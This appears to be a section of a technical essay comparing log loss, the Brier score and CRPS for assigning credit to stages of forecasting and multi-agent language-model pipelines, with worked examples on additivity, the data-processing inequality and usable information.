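Suppose the possible values of the target fall into categories. A forecast assigns probability $r$ to the true category and, within that category, probability $t$ to the true value. It therefore assigns the true value probability $rt$ overall. A loss has **coarse-to-fine additivity** if the loss for predicting the category plus the loss for predicting the value within it always equals the loss for predicting the value directly.

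Polson and Zantedeschi use an example with three outcomes, forecast at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in which the last two form a category. Suppose the second outcome occurs. Its category had probability 0.5, and it had probability 0.6 within that category. The log losses of the two stages add up exactly to the log loss of the direct forecast, since −ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 = 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204 = −ln 0.3. The Brier scores are 0.50 for the category and 0.32 for the outcome within it, which total 0.82, while the direct forecast scores 0.78.

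CRPS has a more basic problem, which is that the scores of the two stages can't always add up to the score of the whole forecast. In the earlier example, the forecast puts 1/2 on no failures, 1/4 on one and 1/4 on four. The program fails one hidden test, so the CRPS is 0.4375 tests. If the coarse categories are "none" and "some", the fine forecast within "some" puts 1/2 on one failure and 1/2 on four. Its CRPS is 0.75 tests, which is more than the loss of the whole forecast. The coarse forecast has no obvious CRPS, because the distance between "none" and "some" isn't defined.

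The difference can change which stage gets more credit. Suppose a bug is in one of 20 functions, with five functions in each of four files. The file stage raises the probability of the right file from 1/4 to 0.8. The function stage raises the probability of the right function within that file from 1/5 to 0.5. Each stage spreads the remaining probability evenly among the other options.

| Loss and question | File stage's credit | Function stage's credit | Total | File stage's share |
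|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, each stage's own question | 1.163 | 0.916 | 2.079 | 56% |
| Log loss, all 20 functions | 1.163 | 0.916 | 2.079 | 56% |
| Brier score, each stage's own question | 0.697 | 0.488 | 1.184 | 59% |
| Brier score, all 20 functions | 0.139 | 0.408 | 0.547 | 25% |

Over all 20 functions, the file stage raises the right function's probability from 0.05 to 0.16, and the function stage raises it from 0.16 to 0.40. Log loss depends on the factors by which the probability rises, 3.2 and 2.5, which are the same on either question. The Brier score depends mostly on the differences in probability, which are small for the file stage when there are many functions.

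The credits in the last row still telescope, so a team can use the Brier score if it converts every stage's output into a forecast over all 20 functions. To do this, the team also needs probabilities for the functions in the wrong files, which the function stage may never have examined.

### The equation behind the theorem

Polson and Zantedeschi call coarse-to-fine additivity "aggregation coherence". They prove that a loss that has this property and is local and strictly proper must be log loss, up to a change of unit and an added constant.

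The main step is short. If the loss is local, it is some function $s$ of the true value's probability. The category costs $s(r)$, the value within it costs $s(t)$, and the direct forecast costs $s(rt)$, so additivity requires

$$s(rt) = s(r) + s(t)$$

Benedetti's argument about independent events led to the same equation, which forces a logarithm. Suppose $s(1/2)$ is 1 bit. Then $s(1/4)$ must be 2 bits, $s(1/8)$ must be 3, and $s(\sqrt{1/2})$ must be 0.5, because two such losses add up to 1. One value therefore fixes the loss at every rational power of 1/2, and continuity fixes the rest. Strict properness adds only that $s(1/2)$ must be positive. Setting $r = 1$ gives $s(1) = 0$, so exact additivity rules out the added constant.

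The three axioms overlap. For smooth losses with three or more outcomes, locality and strict properness already imply log loss, as shown in the previous section. Additivity makes the locality axiom unnecessary if the same loss applies to questions of every size. If the true value is in one category by itself and all the other values are in a second, nothing remains to forecast once the category is known, so the whole loss must equal the loss on a yes-or-no question about the true value. The loss therefore cannot depend on how the forecast spreads probability over the wrong values. The Brier score fails this test in the three-outcome example, where separating the second outcome from the others gives 0.98 instead of 0.78.

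The conclusion therefore depends mostly on additivity, so anyone who wants to avoid it should question additivity first. Polson and Zantedeschi defend additivity with an example. They think predicting a continent and then a country should score the same as predicting the country directly. They also point out that economic data often come in groups, such as income brackets, and that the choice of groups shouldn't affect comparisons between forecasts. This is a good argument when the categories are arbitrary. For example, one team might divide a program by file and another by feature, and the total shouldn't depend on which division they use.

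The argument is weaker when the categories matter in themselves. If editing the wrong file does more damage than editing the wrong function in the right file, a team may want to penalise file errors more. Under log loss, probabilities of 0.5 for the file and 0.6 for the function give the same total as 0.6 and 0.5. Doubling the weight of the file stage's log loss keeps the total strictly proper, but the total no longer equals the log loss of the function forecast, and regrouping the functions changes it. Anyone who wants to penalise near misses on a numerical target less than wide ones also has reason to reject the axiom. Polson and Zantedeschi present the result as conditional on their axioms and don't argue that other objectives are invalid.

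### How much the fine question counts on average

In the three-outcome example, the fine question arises only when one of the last two outcomes occurs. If the forecast is accurate, that is half of the time. The fine question should then contribute half of its own uncertainty to the average, which is how Shannon entropy works:

$$1.030 = 0.693 + 0.5 \times 0.673 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy for the Brier score is 0.62 for the full question, 0.50 for the coarse one and 0.48 for the fine one. Giving the fine question a weight of 0.5 would make the sum 0.74. The weight that works is the square of the category's probability:

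$$0.62 = 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.48$$

Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, show that this weight is what distinguishes Shannon entropy. They consider processes that merge outcomes, such as a report that names the file but leaves out the function, and ask how to measure the information lost. They impose three conditions:

- When one process follows another, the losses add.
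- When a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$ decides which of two processes to run, the loss is $\lambda$ times the loss of one plus $1-\lambda$ times the loss of the other.
- A small change to a process changes the loss only slightly.

The only measures that satisfy all three conditions are constant multiples of the drop in Shannon entropy from before the process to after it. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the additive condition as a rule for processes in series and the coin condition as a rule for processes in parallel.

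The rule for processes in series sounds like the one that matters for a pipeline, but it doesn't single out Shannon entropy. Differences in any entropy telescope, just as stage credits do under any loss. The coin condition, which Baez and colleagues call convex linearity, is the decisive one. When they replace the weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ with $\lambda^\alpha$ and $(1-\lambda)^\alpha$ and keep the other two conditions, the result is a different measure, called Tsallis entropy of order $\alpha$:

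$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

This is the Brier entropy at order 2 and approaches Shannon entropy as the order approaches 1. A family of losses called power scores connects the Brier score and log loss in the same way. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses exponents from 1.25 to 2 and notes that the excess loss, suitably rescaled, approaches Kullback-Leibler divergence as the exponent approaches 1. A fine question that arises half of the time has a weight of 0.25 at exponent 2, 0.42 at exponent 1.25, and 0.5 in the limit.

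The theorem covers only deterministic processes. A stage that samples its output can add randomness, so entropy may increase across the stage and the "loss" may be negative. *The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) is about extending the theorem to such processes.

### Texts and their tokens

A language model's forecast of a text is a long chain of coarse-to-fine steps, because each token narrows down which text it can be. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Its log loss is therefore a sum:

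$$-\log p(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

By the chain rule, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' distributions over texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The expectation is over beginnings written by the first model, so each beginning counts in proportion to how often that model writes it. A change to an early token therefore also affects how much the later divergences count. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition.

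Token-level Brier scores don't add up to the Brier score of the text. Suppose the outcomes in the three-outcome example are words, and the second word occurs. If each word is a single token, the forecast's Brier score is 0.78. If the last two words share a first token and differ in their second, the same forecast has token scores that sum to 0.82. The sum depends on how the model divides text into tokens, so the summed Brier scores of models with different tokenisers are not directly comparable. The log loss is 1.204 nats in both cases.

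For long texts, the token-level Brier credits can add up to far more than the Brier credit for the whole text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with two possible values, and a stage raises the probability of every true token from 0.5 to 0.8. The log-loss credit is 47 nats, and the token-level Brier credits sum to 42. The whole-text Brier score stays very close to 1, because even the improved forecast gives the exact text a probability of only about 2 in 10 billion. The whole-text Brier credit is therefore about 0.0000000004.

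### Training language models with other losses

In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) wanted to train language models with the Brier score. Computing it for whole texts is impractical, so they summed token-level Brier scores instead. This sum is a different loss, but it is still strictly proper because its expected value is lowest only when every token's conditional probabilities are correct, and those determine the probabilities of all texts. Training therefore requires only that the sum has the right minimum, which is a weaker condition than additivity.

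Models trained from scratch learned fastest and performed best with log loss, and did worst with the Brier score. Switching to the Brier score partway through training worked better. It raised a standard English-German translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.6 to 28.0. When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, it averaged 20.9 over four translation tasks with the Brier score and 17.6 with log loss.

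They also tracked several losses while fine-tuning the English-German model. Brier fine-tuning improved both the Brier score and BLEU but made log loss clearly worse. A team that treated this fine-tuning as a stage would give it positive credit under the token-level Brier score and negative credit under log loss.

A later system avoids explicit probabilities altogether. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, compress each chunk of several tokens into a vector and train a model to generate the next vector. The model can produce samples but can't report their probabilities, so log loss is unavailable. Training minimises the energy loss, which for a forecast with independent samples $X$ and $X'$ and true vector $y$ is

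$$2\,E\|X - y\| - E\|X - X'\|$$

The first term penalises samples far from the truth, and the second rewards variety among the samples. When the target is a single number, this score is twice the CRPS. The training loss is a sum over chunks, but its size depends on how the compression arranges the vectors, so it is unsuitable for comparing systems.

For evaluation, the same team uses a form of the Brier score that needs only two samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each sample that matches the true text earns one point, and one point is subtracted if the samples match each other. The average is the Brier score expressed as a reward. The team treats each run of one to four tokens as a single outcome, instead of adding token scores, and takes the geometric mean of the scores for the four lengths. In their conventional models, this measure had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss, so it tracks overall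 quality well. But it doesn't divide an improvement among tokens, and the method would fail for long texts because samples would almost never match.

Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, apply the Brier score to models that generate text by gradually removing noise from vectors at all positions. At each position, the model forecasts the token and then averages the vectors of the possible tokens, weighted by probability. Two different forecasts can have the same average, so the squared error of the vector can't always distinguish them. In one illustration, two forecasts have the same vector error but halved Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.57. Further training with the Brier score produced text with a perplexity of 34.87 on one dataset and 80.08 on another, lower than with either log loss or vector error. Perplexity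 here is the exponential of a separate language model's average log loss per token on the generated text.

In this kind of model, even log losses at different positions may not add up to the log loss of the text. Each position's forecast is based on the same noisy text, but the chain rule requires each token's probability given the true tokens before it. Suppose a two-token text is equally likely to be "yes yes" or "no no". Forecasting each token separately, with probability 1/2 for each word, gives a total log loss of 2 bits, while the correct forecast of the whole text gives 1 bit. Likewise, a fine stage's log loss can be added to the coarse stage's only if the fine stage forecasts the value given the true category.

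A related difficulty is that several plans can lead to the same steps, so there may be no single true plan to score. One can instead credit a plan with how much it raises the log probability of the true steps. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) does this for short notes. One model writes a note, which is credited with how much it raises the average log probability per token that a second model assigns to the true continuation. The main score counts any token's log probability below −2 as −2, which limits the effect of a few badly predicted tokens but means the score no longer corresponds to the probability of the whole text. With natural logarithms, a note that raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 gets no credit for doing so, because both values are below the cut-off of 0.135.

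### Changing one stage's forecast without disturbing another's

Pipelines often combine components with different expertise. A function stage that has no information about which file contains the bug should be able to revise its forecast without affecting the file forecast. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, studied this problem in the prediction market described earlier, where traders are paid according to how much they improve a shared forecast.

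Let $A$ be the event that the bug is in a particular file and $B$ the event that it is in a particular function. A bet on $B$ given $A$ wins or loses money only if $A$ occurs. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, such a bet leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged. With three or more possible outcomes, no other proper scoring rule guarantees this.

Suppose the shared forecast gives a probability of 0.5 to the bug being in the file, split equally between two functions, and 0.5 to it being elsewhere. A trader thinks that if the bug is in this file, it has an 80% chance of being in the first function. The trader can move the two functions' probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.4 and 0.1. Since the probability of a bug elsewhere stays at 0.5, the trader gains or loses nothing under the logarithmic rule if the bug is there.

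Under the Brier score, the same move raises the trader's loss by 0.045, from 0.375 to 0.420, if the bug is elsewhere. To cancel this increase while still giving the first function 80% of the file's probability, the trader must lower the file's probability from 0.5 to 0.472, so an opinion about functions changes the forecast about files.

A pipeline doesn't have to work like a market, because the function stage can report just conditional probabilities and the software can multiply them by the file stage's forecast. This keeps the file forecast intact under any loss. The credit problem remains, though, if a team uses the Brier score over all possible outcomes. The function stage then loses 0.045 whenever the bug is in another file, even though its conditional probabilities don't apply there. Under log loss, it neither gains nor loses credit in those cases.

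The logarithmic rule also preserves independence between other forecasts. In Hanson's example, rain on Wednesday is forecast to be independent of rain on Monday once Tuesday's weather is known. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday changes neither Monday's probability nor that independence. In a pipeline with many components, one component can therefore revise a conditional forecast without anyone having to recheck every relationship elsewhere.

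### Evidence that multiplies

Log-loss credits also add across questions, and a team can use their sum to test whether a stage is useful. If the team checks the results after every question and stops once the evidence looks strong, an ordinary significance test no longer guarantees its stated false positive rate.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, study a kind of evidence that allows it. The evidence is a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a non-negative factor after each question. If the hypothesis under test is true and the expected factor is never more than 1, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. For example, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

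Here the hypothesis is that the forecasts entering a stage already give the true probabilities. Let $p$ be the forecast entering the stage and $p'$ the forecast leaving it. Exponentiating the log-loss credit gives the factor $p'_y/p_y$, and its expected value is

$$\sum_i p_i \frac{p'_i}{p_i} = \sum_i p'_i = 1$$

A team can therefore add up a stage's log-loss credits and reject the hypothesis once the total reaches ln 20, or about 3 nats. Rejection shows only that the incoming forecasts were inaccurate, and recalibration alone might have fixed them.

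Polson and colleagues simulated this test on coin tosses with a true probability of 0.5, using 0.65 as the alternative forecast. When they checked after every toss, for up to 500 tosses, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%. When they refitted the alternative to the same tosses it was scored on, the rate rose to 22.5%. The team must likewise finalize a stage's output forecasts before seeing the answers.

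They prove that, among strictly proper losses, only log loss gives an expected factor of exactly 1 for every pair of forecasts. Unlike the locality theorem, this result also distinguishes log loss from the others on yes-or-no questions. Suppose one stage forecasts the true probability, 1/2, and the next forecasts 3/4. Under the Brier score, the second stage's credit is 0.375 if the event occurs and −0.625 if it doesn't. Exponentiating these credits gives factors of 1.455 and 0.535, which average 0.995. Over 100 such questions, the evidence (the product of the factors) shrinks to an expected 0.61, whereas log loss would keep it at 1.

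Polson and colleagues conclude that every other strictly proper loss gives an expected factor below 1, but this depends on the loss's scale. Doubling the Brier score leaves it strictly proper and raises the expected factor in their example to 1.20. The product would then grow on average even when the incoming forecast was correct, and the false-alarm guarantee would fail. Log loss also has to be measured in nats with no extra multiplier, because doubling it gives an expected factor of 1.25. That scale works for log loss with every pair of forecasts, while no single scale does for the Brier score.

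## What the data-processing inequality allows a later stage to add

Later stages of a pipeline often see only what an earlier stage wrote. A verifier may read a solution without the search results behind it, and a final model may read only the verifier's comments. The data-processing inequality limits how much such a stage can add. We can use this limit to check reported credit, because a gain above it must have another source.

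### Processing the evidence

Let $Y$ be the target, $X$ the evidence the pipeline starts with, $D$ a draft written from the evidence, and $F$ a final answer written from the draft alone. They form a chain:

$$Y \to X \to D \to F$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Once we know the evidence, the draft provides no further information about the target. Once we know the draft, neither does the final answer. The inequality is

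$$I(Y;F) \le I(Y;D) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. For the proof, write the information that evidence and draft provide together in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;D \mid X) = I(Y;D) + I(Y;X \mid D)$$

The term $I(Y;D \mid X)$ is zero because $Y \to X \to D$ is a Markov chain, and $I(Y;X \mid D)$ cannot be negative, so $I(Y;X)$ is at least $I(Y;D)$. Applying the same argument to the draft and the final answer completes the proof.

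Mutual information measures the achievable reduction in expected log loss, but the same limit holds for every proper loss. The generalised entropy $H(q)$ is the smallest expected loss $L(p,q)$ over all forecasts $p$, where $q$ gives the true probabilities. Each $L(p,q)$ is linear in $q$, so $H$ is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions. When several states of the evidence can lead to the same draft, the target's probabilities given the draft are a weighted average of its probabilities given those states. By concavity, the entropy of this average is at least the average of the entropies, so the best achievable expected loss is never lower with the draft than with the evidence.

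Suppose half of all candidate answers are correct, and the evidence sorts them into four equally sized groups whose answers have a 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1 chance of being correct. A first stage labels the 0.9 and 0.7 groups "likely" and the other two "unlikely". The table shows the lowest expected loss a forecaster can reach with each kind of information.

| Information | Log loss (nats) | Single-gap Brier score | Error rate |
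|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The label "likely" or "unlikely" | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The evidence | 0.468 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Working from the label increases log loss by 0.032 nats and the Brier score by 0.01. It doesn't change the error rate, because the best guess is the same for both groups that share a label.

There is also a proof without formulas. Anyone who has the evidence can write the draft and then do whatever the later stage would do, so they can do at least as well as someone who has only the draft. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this argument to compare a single agent that has the full context with agents that pass each other summaries. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, similarly conclude that voting and debate cannot be more informative than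 all the agents' private information combined.

### Re-describing the target

A separate theorem does single out log loss. It also concerns data processing, so it is easy to confuse with the inequality above, but it is about changes to the target rather than to the evidence.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, measure the benefit of evidence as the best expected loss without it minus the best expected loss with it. Write $B(Y;X)$ for this benefit. Their Data Processing Axiom requires

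$$B(T;X) \le B(Y;X)$$

whenever $T$ is a new description of the target that keeps everything relevant to the evidence. This means that once we know $T$, the original value of the target provides no further information about the evidence.

For example, suppose a draft is correct half of the time, contains an arithmetic slip a quarter of the time and misreads the question a quarter of the time. A verifier passes 80% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, whichever error they contain. Its verdict doesn't help distinguish the two errors, so merging them into "wrong" loses nothing relevant. Under log loss, the verdict's benefit is 0.193 nats with either description. Under the Brier score, it is 0.135 with three outcomes and 0.180 with two. The Brier score therefore gives the same verdict a third more credit after the merger, which violates the axiom.

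Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, the benefit must be mutual information, up to a choice of unit, which is the benefit under log loss. If other evidence is already available, as it is for a later stage, the benefit must be conditional mutual information. They don't assume locality or the chain rule.

The proof starts from the fact that, under any loss, the benefit equals the generalised entropy before seeing the evidence minus the average entropy afterwards. Renaming outcomes loses nothing relevant, so one can choose an entropy that treats all outcomes alike without changing the benefit. Now suppose two outcomes have a total probability of $\lambda$, split in proportions $t$ and $1-t$, and the evidence changes $\lambda$ but not $t$. Merging the two outcomes loses nothing relevant, and neither does splitting them again at random. Applying the axiom in both directions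 shows that the benefit cannot depend on $t$. With three outcomes, the entropy must then have the form

$$H = a(\lambda) + \lambda\, b(t)$$

for some functions $a$ and $b$. The distinction between the merged outcomes therefore counts in proportion to the probability that it arises. As the previous section showed, Shannon entropy has this property but the Brier entropy does not. The formula must also hold for whichever pair of outcomes one merges. Setting the resulting expressions equal gives a functional equation that only Shannon entropy solves, up to scale and added linear terms. A further symmetry argument extends the result to more than three outcomes.

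With two outcomes, swapping their names is the only change that preserves all the relevant information, because merging them would leave nothing to predict. Any concave entropy that treats both outcomes alike, including the Brier entropy, satisfies the axiom. Like locality, the theorem is no reason to prefer log loss for a pass/fail target.

Jiao and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that, without it, no single number measures the benefit of the evidence. A team that cares about the type of error can reply that the two descriptions correspond to different questions and may deserve different scores. But if the way the wrong answers are divided up is arbitrary, a team using the Brier score should fix the list of possible answers in advance and avoid comparing credits from pipelines with different lists.

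### Auditing a stage's credit

The limit on processed evidence can serve as an audit. Let $p$ be the forecast leaving one stage, $D$ everything that stage passes on, and $Q_D$ the target's true probabilities given $D$. If the next stage sees only $D$, its expected credit can be at most

$$E[\ell(p,Y)] - E[H(Q_D)]$$

A later stage with no information beyond $D$ can reduce expected log loss by at most the earlier stage's excess loss, the part that better use of $D$ could remove. Suppose the earlier stage labels each event "likely" or "unlikely" and forecasts 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly, when the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected log loss is 0.640 nats, and the lowest loss achievable from the label is 0.500, so a second stage that sees only the label can reduce the loss by at most 0.140 nats. If the second stage's credit is 0.25 nats on enough questions to rule out chance, at least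 0.11 nats must come from new information or an error in the evaluation.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's failure rate in the same way, into a minimum set by the information the planner has and an excess caused by using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce only the excess, while reading another source record can also lower the minimum. In one example, a service centre has capacity for eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last. If a report states only that some provider is available for an appointment, a reviewer can work out that a complete plan exists but cannot name the provider without opening the record.

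A later stage can get new information from tests, retrieval, the original problem or another model's training. A team can check for this by rerunning the stage with its tools switched off and only the earlier stage's output in its prompt. If the credit disappears, the stage was relying on something outside that output. Knowledge in a different model's weights is harder to remove, but the team can try the earlier stage's model in the later role. If that model earns less credit, the later model may know more or reason better. Giving the earlier model the relevant facts as text helps separate these explanations.

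**Better use of existing information** includes correcting miscalibration and noticing something in the draft that the earlier stage overlooked. A team can test for it by recalibrating the earlier forecast on separate questions and by giving the earlier model more time with the same text. If these changes reduce the later stage's credit, the part removed didn't require new information. The excess loss is hard to estimate because the best forecaster a team has found gives only an upper limit on the lowest achievable loss. A credit above the estimated excess is therefore a reason to look for new information, but it doesn't prove that the later stage had any.

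New information and poor use can also occur together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice on a person's decisions into the value of the new information and a penalty for using it badly. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the value. One cause of the penalty is counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a stage receives an accurate forecast of 0.8 and a second report based on the same evidence, but treats the report as independent. It multiplies the odds by 4 again and forecasts 0.941. The report adds no new information and the penalty is 0.115 nats, so the expected credit is −0.115 nats.

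Evaluation errors include leaked answers, recalibration on the scored questions, and information that will be missing when people use the system. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical example of the last error. An early version of a hospital's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.47 after researchers excluded predictions made once there were signs that clinicians had begun planning treatment. The records contained traces of the clinicians' suspicions, though no information from the future. Yang and colleagues caution that the exclusion also changes the mix of patients, so the drop does not measure how much those traces contributed.

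A pipeline has the same problem if its verifier runs tests that were written from the reference solution and won't exist in normal use. To catch these errors, a team should store exactly what each stage saw. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) does this for a three-agent chain whose last agent never sees the original text. The team can also give a stage drafts from unrelated questions. If its forecasts still beat the base rate, it has some source of information besides the draft.

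### What stages lose by passing messages

A forecast that is useful for scoring a stage can be a poor message to the next one. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If the order and the delivery are independent and both types are equally likely, each agent correctly gives a 50% probability of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these probabilities leaves a loss of 0.693 nats, while exchanging the connector types reduces it to zero.

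Chu and Shen calculated how much information exact probability reports would lose and compared that loss with language models' performance. In one task, each of two agents had a noisy sensor reading, which was informative by itself, and one bit of a code, which was informative only when combined with the other agent's bit. In all nine versions, Qwen3.5-27B's extra log loss was within 0.020 nats of the calculated value. In another task, matching orders to products, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave 60. When the agents' observations were independent given the true answer, their probabilities were enough to recover the exact joint forecast. In general, though, a team should score stages by their forecasts and pass the underlying facts from one stage to the next.

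Bu and colleagues measured how much accuracy pipelines lose through such messages by running each pipeline with and without the original problem visible to later stages. They tested pipelines of three or four language-model calls with 21 open-weight models, using 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. In the main comparisons, the largest gain from seeing the problem was 40.5 percentage points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the case described in the first section. Even with the problem visible, that pipeline fell well short of a single call to the same model, which solved 79.5%. Of 118 comparisons, 70 remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives, and 54 after a stricter one that limits the chance of any false positive.

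The gain came from the content of the original problem, not from the longer prompt. On GSM-Hard, the other benchmark, Bu and colleagues added a placebo that had the problem's layout and word count but at most one of its words. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy did not improve on any of the three models tested. Adding half of the problem text helped very little, perhaps because a mathematics problem with a missing condition often cannot be solved.

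When one stage of a three-stage pipeline had to list only the numerical quantities and the question, gemma-3-12B's score on MATH-500 dropped by 36.5 points. Asking the stage to also keep the relationships between the quantities reduced the drop to 7.0 points. The same change reduced the drop for all nine models tested.

If only one stage can see the problem again, it should be a stage after the message that loses information. Showing the problem to the stage after that message worked better than showing it to the stage before on all seven models and both benchmarks. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to the stage before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while showing it to the stage after recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points available. The data-processing inequality suggests why, since information restored before a poor summary still has to pass through that summary.

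The comparison did not give both versions the same amount of compute, so some of the difference could reflect the additional reasoning that seeing the full problem allowed. The benchmarks were also mathematical, and a small test on a different kind of task showed smaller losses. Even when every stage saw the problem, the pipelines averaged 7.0 points below a single call across all the configurations tested, so missing information explains only part of the loss from dividing the work.

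### A ceiling for the whole pipeline

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the inequality to set a limit on what a model can achieve from a given input. For an input $X$ and a target output $Y$, the reliability ceiling is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the Shannon entropy of the target. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the target that the input can remove.

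The proof applies the inequality three times. The model's output has no more information about the target than its internal representation does, the representation has no more than the input, and the input has no more than the input combined with all missing context. The bound needs only the first two steps. The third shows that supplying missing context could raise the ceiling, and retrieval or a tool result $C$ raises it by $I(C;Y \mid X)/H(Y)$.

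Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of eight functions, and an error message narrows it down to two. The message provides 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the function, so the ceiling is 2/3. Adding more stages that read only the message cannot raise the ceiling, but adding a test that distinguishes the two remaining functions raises it to 1. Accuracy has a different limit, because the best guess from the message alone is right half the time.

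The bound assumes that a model's weights are fixed and unrelated to the missing context. If training has stored a relevant fact in the weights, that fact must be counted as part of the input. A pipeline whose second model has different training data may therefore have a higher ceiling than its first model alone, even without retrieval.

### Readers with limited computation

The main objection to these limits is that they assume unlimited computation. A mathematics problem usually determines its answer, so the reliability ceiling is 1 and the best achievable loss is zero as soon as the pipeline has read the problem. The inequality then places no useful limit on what later stages can gain by working on the problem. Majumdar notes that computing a fully determined answer may still be intractable.

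Chu and Shen give a small example of a gain from computation alone. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one entry. With the same prompt, the model answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when allowed up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when allowed up to 32,768. The extra reasoning added no information in Shannon's sense, but a stage that did it would deserve credit.

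Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, account for such gains by limiting the forecaster. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of forecasting methods available to a reader, and let $f[X]$ be the forecast that method $f$ makes from $X$. The usable entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any of these methods achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

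Usable information is how much lower this loss is than the lowest expected loss the same reader can reach without the input. The definition requires that the reader can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing can increase usable information when the reader is more limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The message contains as much Shannon information as the original text for someone who knows the public key and has unlimited computing power. An ordinary reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

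In the two-connector example, suppose a reader can only add up a separate weight for each connector, as logistic regression does. Neither connector favours a match by itself, so the reader's usable information is zero. A stage that compares the connectors and outputs "match" or "no match" raises the usable information to one bit, even though the mutual information is one bit both before and after. The stage adds no usable information for a reader that can compare the connectors itself.

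A stage's usable credit can therefore be defined as

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid D) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid F)$$

where $D$ is the text entering the stage and $F$ the text leaving it. These credits telescope if the reader stays the same throughout. In an audit, a sensible choice of reader is the earlier stage's model with its usual time limit. If a longer time limit lets that model get the same result from $D$, the later stage contributed computation that the earlier model could have done itself.

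Usable information can also be measured for individual questions, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. This measure can be negative when an input misleads the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) covers the usable information that one signal adds to another, which is closer to what a later stage contributes.

Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from data if the set of methods is not too complex. Their guarantee is loose for small credits. If log probabilities range from −5 to 5 nats, the error margin with 10,000 questions is 0.245 nats at 90% confidence, plus an allowance for the complexity of the methods.

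*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the idea beyond prediction of a chosen target. It proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. The measure excludes content that looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. By this measure, computation can create information, and the amount of information depends on the order of the data.

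Limited attention creates a similar exception to the argument for a single agent. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument requires equal token budgets and an agent that reasons as well over long contexts as over short ones. Separate tools or contexts can also give several agents an advantage. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that Tran and Kiela themselves found that the single agent's advantage reversed when they heavily corrupted the context.

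Anchan and Sen model the trade-off between long contexts and lossy handoffs. They define the loss of each step as minus the logarithm of its chance of success. In an illustrative ledger task, a single agent's loss at transaction $t$ is $0.007 + 0.002t$, which rises because its context keeps growing. Using a fresh agent for each transaction gives a loss of 0.0105 per transaction, plus 0.02 per handoff. With these numbers, fresh agents have the better overall chance of success when the task has 22 or more transactions.

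They then tested the model on a real ledger task, with a fresh agent taking over every five steps. From measurements of a single agent and of individual handoffs, they predicted that dividing the work would improve accuracy on tasks longer than 10 steps. The divided system was more accurate at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter tasks, so the exact crossover remains a prediction.

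## Choosing between log loss, Brier score and CRPS

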